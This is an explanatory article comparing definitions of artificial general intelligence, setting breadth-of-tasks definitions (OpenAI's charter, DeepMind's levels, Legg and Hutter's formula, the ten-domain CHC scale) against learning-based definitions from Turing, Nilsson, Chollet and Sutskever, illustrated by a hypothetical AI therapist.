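# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: breadth of tasks or self-directed improvement in a profession

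## What the term AGI was meant to name, and the words the dispute uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can work on many kinds of problems, unlike a narrow system such as a chess program, which can only play chess. Beyond this basic idea, researchers, companies and governments use the term for quite different things and disagree about what "general" requires.

Many informed people would call only one of the following two systems AGI, but they would disagree about which one. The first starts work as a mediocre therapist that misses what a good clinician would catch and falls back on stock advice. But it keeps track of which clients recover, works out what went wrong with the others, changes its approach and checks whether the change helped. Two years later it is good at the job, although its makers never modified it. The second passes every test anyone sets it on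 the day of its release, but it learns nothing from its clients and treats the thousandth exactly as it would have treated the first. The example would work equally well with a lawyer or a teacher.

### Where the term came from

The earliest usually cited use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote out of concern about arms races. By AGI he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. His examples are mostly whole jobs, such as running a mine or planning a battle. He set consciousness aside as irrelevant. He also pointed out that a factory could copy such a machine "without a 20-year educational process", which is an argument against caring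 whether each machine learns on the job, since copies of a machine that knows the work would know it too.

The people who made the term popular had not read him. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), he emailed friends to ask for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the main alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The book came out in November 2006 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

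The new term drew a contrast with systems like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which had beaten Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. Some researchers felt that the field had lost sight of its original goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" used to sort colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games. She has a point, since some of that work on games later helped the whole field.

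The early texts contain both of the ideas now in dispute, so neither side can claim the original meaning for itself. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel list five things that a system roughly like human general intelligence should have. Three concern solving problems, in general and in particular domains. The other two are the ability to learn from its environment and from teachers, and the ability to get better at new types of problem with experience. They argue that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, was not general, because "there is no learning involved". Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, went further and made self-directed learning a requirement for AGI.

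The emphasis on learning then faded. In *agi (disambiguation)*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun finds that definitions drifted towards whatever was measurable and achievable, which mostly meant performance on human jobs and tests. Physical tasks dropped out too. Mitchell notes that once robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently the term has come to suggest superhuman ability, which Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats as confusing how capable a system is with how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general even though they could barely string a paragraph together.

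### The words the dispute uses

A task is a bounded piece of work with a result that someone can judge on its own, such as drafting a clause or marking an essay. A role is an occupation as practised, with an open-ended set of duties towards particular people over time and someone answerable for the result, such as teaching a class until June. Sun writes that "most jobs are more than bundles of tasks" because they also call for agency, dealing with people and adapting to change.

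A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can take the same test. Benchmark designers use tasks because they can score them, but the scores give only indirect evidence of whether a system can fill a role. Mitchell warns that a machine that scores as well as a human candidate on the bar exam cannot necessarily do what that candidate could do in practice.

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models or have one at their core. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, the weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training is the process that sets the weights. The training software takes a passage, measures how far off the model's prediction was, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

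w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the error, ∇L for how the error changes as each weight changes, and η for a small step size. The software repeats this step over an enormous quantity of text, and later rounds of training reward good whole answers rather than good next words. Deployment comes after training, when the company makes the model available to its users. The weights usually stop changing at that point, even if millions of people talk to the model.

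A model whose weights no longer change can still learn in a limited way from its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation and any documents the user has supplied. If the window contains three of a law firm's letters, the model will probably write the fourth in the house style. This learning is useful, but it lasts only as long as the letters stay in the window. Some products save notes and paste them into later conversations, so there is no sharp distinction between a system that remembers its clients and one that doesn't. From here on, a frozen system means one whose weights, stored notes and instructions all stay the same during use. In continual learning, by contrast, the system learns during use and keeps what it learns without wiping out what it knew before.

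Level is how well a system performs now, and slope is how fast its performance changes with experience. Suppose one AI therapist scores 60 out of 100 on some measure of how clients fare and gains a tenth of a point with each client, while another scores 80 and stays there. If the first keeps gaining at that rate, it catches up after 200 clients and then pulls ahead, though real learners don't keep up such gains forever. A single test measures only level. To measure slope, a tester has to test at least twice, with experience in between, and then find out where the gain came from. If the company releases a better model every six months, clients may not care why the product improved, but the company's engineers made the improvement. Self-directed improvement means that the system itself finds the fault, chooses the change and checks the result.

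### Whether to keep the word at all

No definition of AGI has won, mainly because the candidates measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts them by what each counts as the achievement: doing tasks, replacing paid labour, reaching a given level on a scale of capabilities, matching the profile of human mental abilities, or acquiring new skills efficiently. A further position rejects a yes-or-no verdict. Better evidence about what systems can do will not settle which definition to use. The phrase "human-level" doesn't help much either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that humans differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the scores. The same objection applies equally to "learns as well as a human".

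In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that it is time to give up the term AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The vagueness did little harm while every real system was far from meeting any of the definitions, because the term still indicated the rough direction of progress a speaker had in mind. If progress had been even, systems might also have met the various definitions at about the same time. Instead, systems are far above human performance at some things and below it at others, and the best now meet some definitions but fall well short of others. Some serious people announce that AGI is here (OpenAI suggested as much in September 2026), while others put it a decade or more away. One speaker may mean a 2025 chatbot with tools, and another a machine that could run civilization without us. Toner would rather that people name the milestone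 they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, or AI as adaptable as humans.

Her diagnosis is hard to fault, but the proposed solution is only partial, because "as adaptable as humans" is nearly the learning idea renamed, and somebody still has to decide how adaptable that is and how to test for it. Dropping the term AGI also leaves the case of the mediocre therapist just as awkward.

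A different complaint is that definitions of AGI present value judgements as technical decisions. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a paper for the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, starts from the philosophical idea of a thick concept, which both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is one example. "Intelligent" is another, because calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it. The paper then goes through the choices people make when defining AGI or human-level AI.

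Definitions of AGI differ in which work they count. OpenAI's charter requires outperforming humans at most "economically valuable work", which ranks paid work above other work. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" proposal leaves out physical tasks without explanation, whereas the coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Authors also choose which tasks to treat as central. Two prominent researchers declared in 2023 that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, which implies that arithmetic and factual accuracy, both weak points of the models at the time, matter less. Authors disagree over whether generality matters at all. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a machine could match human performance without it.

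Definitions also differ on what intelligence is. They differ on whether a machine must think as people do or whether the outcome is enough, whether a group such as a firm can be intelligent, and whether a definition must be measurable. Another question is whether a single factor, which psychologists call g, lies behind human test scores, and whether to expect an equivalent in software. The choice that bears most on the professions is whether intelligence means only reaching given goals or also includes judging which goals are worth having. For example, a therapist who efficiently helps a client towards whatever the client first asked for may be doing the job badly.

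Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think every definition depends on such judgements, and they object only to hiding them. Their best example is the "Levels of AGI" proposal, whose stated aim is a common language for comparing systems, but which rejects a rival definition partly because that definition might create safety risks. That may be a good reason, but it is not a neutral one. Their argument could wrongly suggest that the results of applying a definition must also be a matter of opinion. Whether a learner passed a driving test is a fact, even though the pass mark reflects a judgement about acceptable danger.

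This is also the best reply to Toner, because a definition determines what a tester has to measure and what a company may claim. Aguilera Briones tested one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against the families of definition, using the same systems throughout and evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under the definition based on task performance. It failed under the capability-ladder, psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and could not be judged under the economic one because there was not enough evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates that the verdict depends on the definition more than it proves it.

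Forecasts show the same thing. In the surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, experts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. These forecasts predate the systems of 2026 and may be badly wrong. Still, 69 years is a remarkable gap between two questions that sound alike, one about tasks and the other about labour as a whole.

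The definition of AGI also has financial and legal consequences. According to press reports that Sun recounts, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems able to reach $100 billion in profits, and meeting that threshold would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no regulation could fit all the definitions. People will keep making claims about AGI whether or not the term is worth keeping, so it is useful to ask which definition a claim relies on.

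For the question about the therapist, most of the candidate definitions are of two kinds. Under a breadth definition, a system is AGI if it performs well enough across a wide enough set of tasks or abilities. Under a learning definition, it is AGI if it can acquire new skills or jobs well enough, whatever it knows at the start.

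## Definitions by breadth of tasks and abilities

Most well-known breadth definitions of AGI include the ability to learn, so an AI therapist that passed every test on the day of its release but never learned from a client would not fully satisfy them. Google DeepMind's levels include learning among the tasks, an agent that cannot learn scores badly on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives learning a tenth of the marks. OpenAI's charter, however, leaves learning out.

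### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it is unclear whether "most" should be measured by jobs, wages or tasks. In an economy of 60 clerks earning $30,000 each and 40 lawyers earning $90,000 each, a system that outperforms all of the clerks and none of the lawyers beats humans at 60% of the jobs. The clerks earn only a third of the wages, however, so the system falls well short of "most" by that measure. If every job consists of ten tasks, and the system also outperforms lawyers at eight of theirs but not at the two that clients hire them for, it beats humans at 92% of all tasks but still only 60% of the jobs.

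Wages are also a flawed measure because pay for a kind of work tends to fall once a machine does it cheaply, so the system's successes would gradually drop out of the count. Preventing this would require a list of occupations and their pay from a fixed year, and the charter doesn't name one. Aguilera Briones adds that the charter doesn't specify how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may have, or what it may cost. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd uses a much stricter reading, under which an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. He thinks AI has clearly not reached that point.

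Whether a definition refers to tasks or jobs also determines whether learning matters. A system that retains nothing can outperform people at a long list of separate tasks. In a whole job, however, it is eventually at a disadvantage to a person who after a year knows the clients, the firm and the mistakes to avoid. But the charter's wording allows this knowledge to come from anywhere, so a model that a company retrained every month on the previous month's cases might meet the definition without ever improving itself.

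For some years a great deal of money depended on this phrase. In 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights were to lapse once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through the companies' announcements. The charter's wording was too loose for a contract. The press later reported a $100 billion profit test, which came from an undisclosed 2023 agreement. That sum was roughly the maximum profit to which the earliest investors were entitled, so the threshold was based on a cap on investors' returns rather than on a measure of intelligence.

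OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The declaration would also have less effect on Microsoft's rights. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including systems built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

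In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI trigger from their contract. Both had every reason to settle what AGI meant, but they found it easier to remove the term. Under the amended terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirms this and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The newspaper gives the charter's sentence, not the profit figure, as the clause's definition of AGI, so outsiders can't easily tell which test the panel would have applied.

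### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed replacing the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches the median of adults who have the relevant skill, an Expert system the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso system the 99th. A Superhuman system beats everybody. The other axis has two positions, narrow and general. They class the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso system. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

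A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise it. The proposal rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI because they wrote short essays competently but did most other things less well. Aguilera Briones points out that the level closest to what people had usually meant by AGI was Competent AGI, which no public system had reached. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreads the chatbots' rating as competent narrow AI and not AGI, an understandable mistake because a system with such mixed results could plausibly fit either category.

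The levels have the same problem with "most" as the charter, and they were published without a set of tests. The newsletter *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (Agentic Phenomenology, 2026) reports that DeepMind has since published a taxonomy of ten cognitive domains and launched a $200,000 hackathon on evaluation, which suggests that the company also sees the lack of tests as a problem.

Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a precondition of generality, so it carries more weight than any single task. But they don't say how much a system must learn, how fast, or how long it must retain what it learns. A model might qualify even if it learned a firm's house style in one conversation and lost it by the next. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could reach a high level of AGI while a person told it what to learn and checked whether it had.

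### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg had earlier tried to define intelligence without using human beings as the yardstick. He and Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence and in 2007 condensed them into one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that they never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) measures the complexity of μ as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra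 bit of program length. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and Υ, a capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

Scoring well requires learning, even though learning does not appear in the formula, because the agent does not know which environment it is in. Suppose two environments each have two levers and allow ten pulls. In the first, each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are reversed. The two programs are about equally long, so the environments have about the same weight. An agent that always pulls left gets a total of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, an average of 0.5. An agent that tries the left lever and switches if it gets no reward totals 1 and 0.9, an average of 0.95. Conflicts like this occur throughout E, so no fixed habit does well in every environment.

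However, this is learning within one environment. The agent starts afresh in each, so it can't use what it learned about levers in the next one, whereas a therapist who retrains as a teacher keeps many useful skills. The total also combines initial skill with speed of learning, so an agent that starts well and learns slowly can tie with one that starts badly and learns fast. A model whose weights never change can count as a learner here, provided that the whole history fits into its context window.

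Nobody can compute the score, because E is infinite and no program can find K(μ) for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Even without these problems, the weights would suit professions poorly. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than that of the lever game counts for 1/1,024 as much. A clinic full of clients would need far more than ten extra bits, so an agent could be hopeless at therapy and lose almost none of its score.

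### Ten domains of human ability

Psychologists have long had a working definition of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* calls it surprising that AI researchers argued about the term largely without using that definition. Hendrycks and colleagues, who do use it, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which guides the design of most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. Scores that move together point to one broad ability, such as reasoning or short-term memory. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, which is the evidence for a general factor.

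*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how the list came about. A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical and sensory ones, including smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
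| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
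| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Another version of the paper gives GPT-5 a score of 58%. In both versions, the total score roughly doubled in two years, and none of the gain came from long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero.

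The tests in that domain use everyday tasks, such as summarising the ending of a novel draft from yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to the new standard the user and the system discussed this week. The reasoning domain includes one more point for learning, given for inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and GPT-5 scored zero there too. Learning is therefore already part of this breadth definition, and a system that retains nothing can reach 90% but never 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with that score and no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", and they advise publishing the whole profile along with the total.

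Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how a product can hide a model's lack of memory. Its makers can put weeks of documents into a long context window or let the model search a database. They call these workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that long contexts are expensive and stop working for tasks that build up over days or weeks. But the tests only measure whether the system remembers, so a product that searches its own saved notes might pass some of them, and the grader would have to decide whether that counts.

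Self-directed improvement requires much more than memory storage, so a system could earn all ten points for storage without ever getting better at its job. For example, a therapist may remember that a client disliked a suggestion without having worked out why the treatment is failing.

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, expects the total score to rise quickly. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) conclude that ordinary engineering can close most of the gaps. The exception is continual learning, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His forecast depends largely on progress in continual learning, because perfect scores in the other nine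 domains add up to only 90 points, and a system needs more than half of the 10 points for memory storage to pass 95%.

There is little data so far to check the forecast against. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relies on the original scores. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, and the systems of 2026 may do considerably better or have the same gap in their abilities.

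### How to add up the scores

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%, which is high despite the complete failure in one domain. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is zero. Neither mean is satisfactory. If the failed domain rises from 0% to 1%, the system is hardly any better, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 57%, while the arithmetic mean rises by 0.1 percentage points.

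The disagreement is about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, says that they mostly cannot, since reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on storage, and proposes a measure that covers a range of answers. It uses a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The numbers s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. M_p is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1, which penalizes weaknesses even more. Fourati calculates M_p for values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve as the final score. Zeros would break the calculation, so Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number.

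GPT-5's curve starts at 58% at the lenient end and falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and almost zero at p = −0.5 and below. Its average is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. The 16% is not meaningful, because GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, and replacing its zero score with a number a million times smaller than the one used would have given about 4%. The 24% average is more reliable, since using the true zero gives about 22%.

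The two ways of combining domain scores give very different results for a system that cannot learn. If it is perfect in the other nine domains, it gets 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and a little under 40% on Fourati's. Fourati also considered a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean rises by only three points, but its coherence score, by the formula above, rises from 24% to about 55%. Because a modest memory more than doubles the coherence score, the score is sensitive to a single missing ability but is a poor measure of overall progress.

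Fourati supports the lower number by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. These scores are closer to 24% than to 58%, but they are weak support because the percentages measure different things and need not agree.

The domain scores are themselves sums of smaller scores. When Fourati applies the stricter rule, the geometric mean, inside the domains as well, GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing drops to nearly zero because the model failed at rhythm and musical judgement. By that standard, a tone-deaf professor is not generally intelligent. Neither average accounts for how much a gap matters in a particular job. An AI therapist can do without a sense of rhythm, but being unable to learn from its clients is a serious defect.

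### Who chooses the tasks

One advantage of breadth definitions is that anyone can read the list of abilities, give two systems the same tasks and compare the results. Another is that a system can't qualify on a single ability. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics, for example, earned it only ten points. Breadth definitions also suit users, who mostly care what a system can do for them, not how it acquired the ability. Aguilera Briones, who is generally sceptical of claims that AGI has arrived, grants that if a system produces expert results across a wide span of paid cognitive work, demanding something further can look like "metaphysics obstructing an obvious practical fact".

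Some of these advantages conflict. Companies can train their models on public questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a dataset, and recommend that testers rephrase questions or write similar ones. But then the testers choose the questions, so two of them may reach different totals for the same system.

A more serious objection is that a result is only as general as the set of tasks behind it, and the person making the claim often picks the set. Aguilera Briones raises this objection against people who call a system AGI because it beats humans at many tasks. They can widen or narrow the set after seeing the results to get the answer they want. He would require them to fix the domains in advance and openly declare any later change. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues fares well under this rule, since psychologists settled the broad abilities long before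 chatbots existed. The charter's definition fares worse, because whoever applies the phrase "most economically valuable work" has to choose the list of occupations.

A fixed list of abilities still leaves some choices to whoever writes the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the human tests and, as they acknowledge, chose the weights. They weighted the abilities equally, so continual learning counts as much as hearing.

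In people, performance on a sample of tasks reveals a lot about performance on others, because abilities go together. Language models used to be similar. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models in 2023 and 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are a small sample, but if the trend is real, a good score on the chosen tasks has become weaker evidence about the rest, and the choice of tasks now matters more. Tests borrowed from psychology may also mislead. The same paper reports that a ranking of language models by their scores on human psychometric tests did not match the ranking by their behavior on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

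Some firms that don't build AI also set their own tests for AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, declares that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra meets the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Forrester was right to publish the definition first, but it also judged the result and sells the advice that follows from it. It concedes that today's models do not "adapt to your preferences over months", which is most of what was missing for anyone who defines AGI by the ability to learn.

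## Definitions by the ability to learn a job

Learning definitions of AGI often fail to distinguish the ability to learn any job from the ability to keep improving at one. A system that people could teach any job in a month, but that stopped learning the day it started work, would have only the first ability. In its second year as a lawyer, it would be no better than on its first day. The mediocre therapist that improves for two years would have only the second ability if it could never learn law or teaching. Most of the texts that support the learning view are about learning new jobs, so they give less support than they seem to for counting the therapist as AGI.

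### Turing's child machine and Nilsson's employment test

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it, because writing an adult mind by hand would take too long. He guessed that a machine would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human in conversation. At his pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need some fifty years to write that much. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try a better design.

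Part of the teaching would work by reward and punishment. A reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and a punishment makes it less likely. Turing noted that this is a very slow way to teach, because each signal carries little information. Identifying one letter of the alphabet can take five yes-or-no answers, so a child who had to discover a whole poem this way, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times. He therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in language as well.

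People mostly direct the learning in this scheme, since the teacher chooses the lessons and the experimenter redesigns the pupil. But Turing thought the machine might work out some rules for itself, such as not using a method once it has proved that another is quicker, which is a small case of self-directed improvement. He also expected a machine that had learned its behaviour to make mistakes, as people do. However, he proposed learning only as a way to build the machine. His test was a conversation, which a machine programmed by hand by sixty people could also have passed.

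Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, made learning part of the goal in a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* In a passage that the Foresight Institute reproduces, he also proposed a pure breadth test, an "employment test" that would replace Turing's and measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample of jobs includes paralegal, marriage and family counselor, roofer's helper and dishwasher. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those things, which is true of humanity as a whole, although no single person could pass the test.

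In the same article, Nilsson argues for a different kind of system from the one the test rewards. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes the article's summary, in which he calls for general-purpose, "educable" systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Such a system would start with limited built-in abilities, which must include the ability to improve through learning.

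Nilsson drew his sample from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). A collection of 1,500 separate programs, one for each job, would score 100% on the employment test even if none of the programs could learn anything. An educable system that could master any job in a week would score 0% on its first day and only 2% after 30 weeks. Nilsson rejected the collection of special-purpose programs as a research strategy, but his test doesn't rule it out.

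Adams and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2009 workshop, adopted Nilsson's educable system as their goal for AGI and added requirements. The system must take on new tasks without being reprogrammed, and it must learn bit by bit while in use. Its structure may change over time, even dramatically, but the system must make those changes itself. They contrasted this with Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Moving Watson to insurance work would require extensive reprogramming, which they compared to performing brain surgery on a person for each new sort of task. They offered the requirements as a starting point for discussion, but of these early texts, theirs comes closest to requiring self-directed improvement.

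### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, went further and proposed measuring learning itself. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough data or hand-written rules can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with a system that is useless at everything else.

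The scope is the set of tasks over which someone measures the system. Priors are whatever the system already has that bears on a task before it starts to practise. Experience is the relevant information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the test go beyond what the practice prepared the system for. Chollet's full formula also weights tasks by their value and fixes the level of skill to reach. Without those refinements, the score for one task is roughly:

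score = G / (P + E)

Here G is the generalisation difficulty, P the priors and E the experience, and the system's intelligence is its average score over the scope.

Suppose two systems learn to spot unfair clauses in leases, the first from 50 practice leases and the second from 5,000, and both then catch 90% of the unfair clauses in an unfamiliar kind of lease. Chollet measures the quantities in units of information, but this example counts leases for simplicity. If both systems start with knowledge worth ten leases, and G is 6 for both, the first scores 6 / (10 + 50) = 0.1 and the second scores 6 / (10 + 5,000), or about 0.0012. The first is more than 80 times as efficient, although both would score the same on a test of final skill.

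A third system also needs only 50 leases, but its makers built in knowledge of property law equivalent to another 4,950 leases. Its score is 6 / (4,960 + 50), the same as the slow learner's, because its makers did the learning in advance. If the test leases are near copies of the practice leases, G and the score are both close to zero, however little practice the system had.

The priors also make the definition hard to apply. Chollet defines his quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can compute them exactly. Even a rough estimate is difficult when the system is a language model, because its training data may include thousands of leases and its makers may not know how many. Chollet tries to get round this problem with his ARC-AGI puzzles, which are meant to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has.

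Under Chollet's definition, it also doesn't matter who directed the learning. A system that learns quickly from a good teacher scores as well as one that finds its own mistakes. The AI therapist that takes two years to become good would score poorly, even though it improved itself, if a human trainee with similar preparation reached the same standard with a tenth of the clients.

### Knowing every job and being able to learn every job

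Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term AGI has misdirected the field. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that the reaction against narrow systems gave the term too broad a meaning, an AI that can do everything. Pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, then reinforced that idea, he said, because more pre-training made a model better at nearly everything at once. But by that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because a person has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning to make up for it.

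Whether he is right about human beings depends on the definition. No single person could pass Nilsson's employment test, but Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard at the abilities of a well-educated adult, so any well-educated adult meets it.

What Sutskever would build instead is something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much yet. Its makers would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and its deployment would include a period of learning by trial and error. Patel put the contrast in terms of jobs. OpenAI's charter, as he remembered it, describes a finished mind that can do every single job, while Sutskever was proposing a mind that "can learn to do every single job", and that, Patel added, is superintelligence. Sutskever agreed. (The charter actually asks only for "most" economically valuable work.)

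Both speakers in the interview use "AGI" for a mind that already knows every job and "superintelligence" for one that can learn every job. Someone who cites the interview to show that an imperfect learner is AGI therefore uses their idea but changes their terms. The word "superintelligence" is partly justified, since no person could learn every job in one lifetime.

The ability to copy such a learner is another reason to expect it to overtake people. Patel points out that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they learned, which human minds can't do. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 clients to become a good therapist, far more than a person would. One copy that takes on 20 new clients a week would need nearly ten years. A thousand copies that pool their experience could take on that many in half a week, although they would still have to wait months to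 find out how the clients fared. With enough copies, a learner that is very inefficient by Chollet's measure could still become good at a job quickly.

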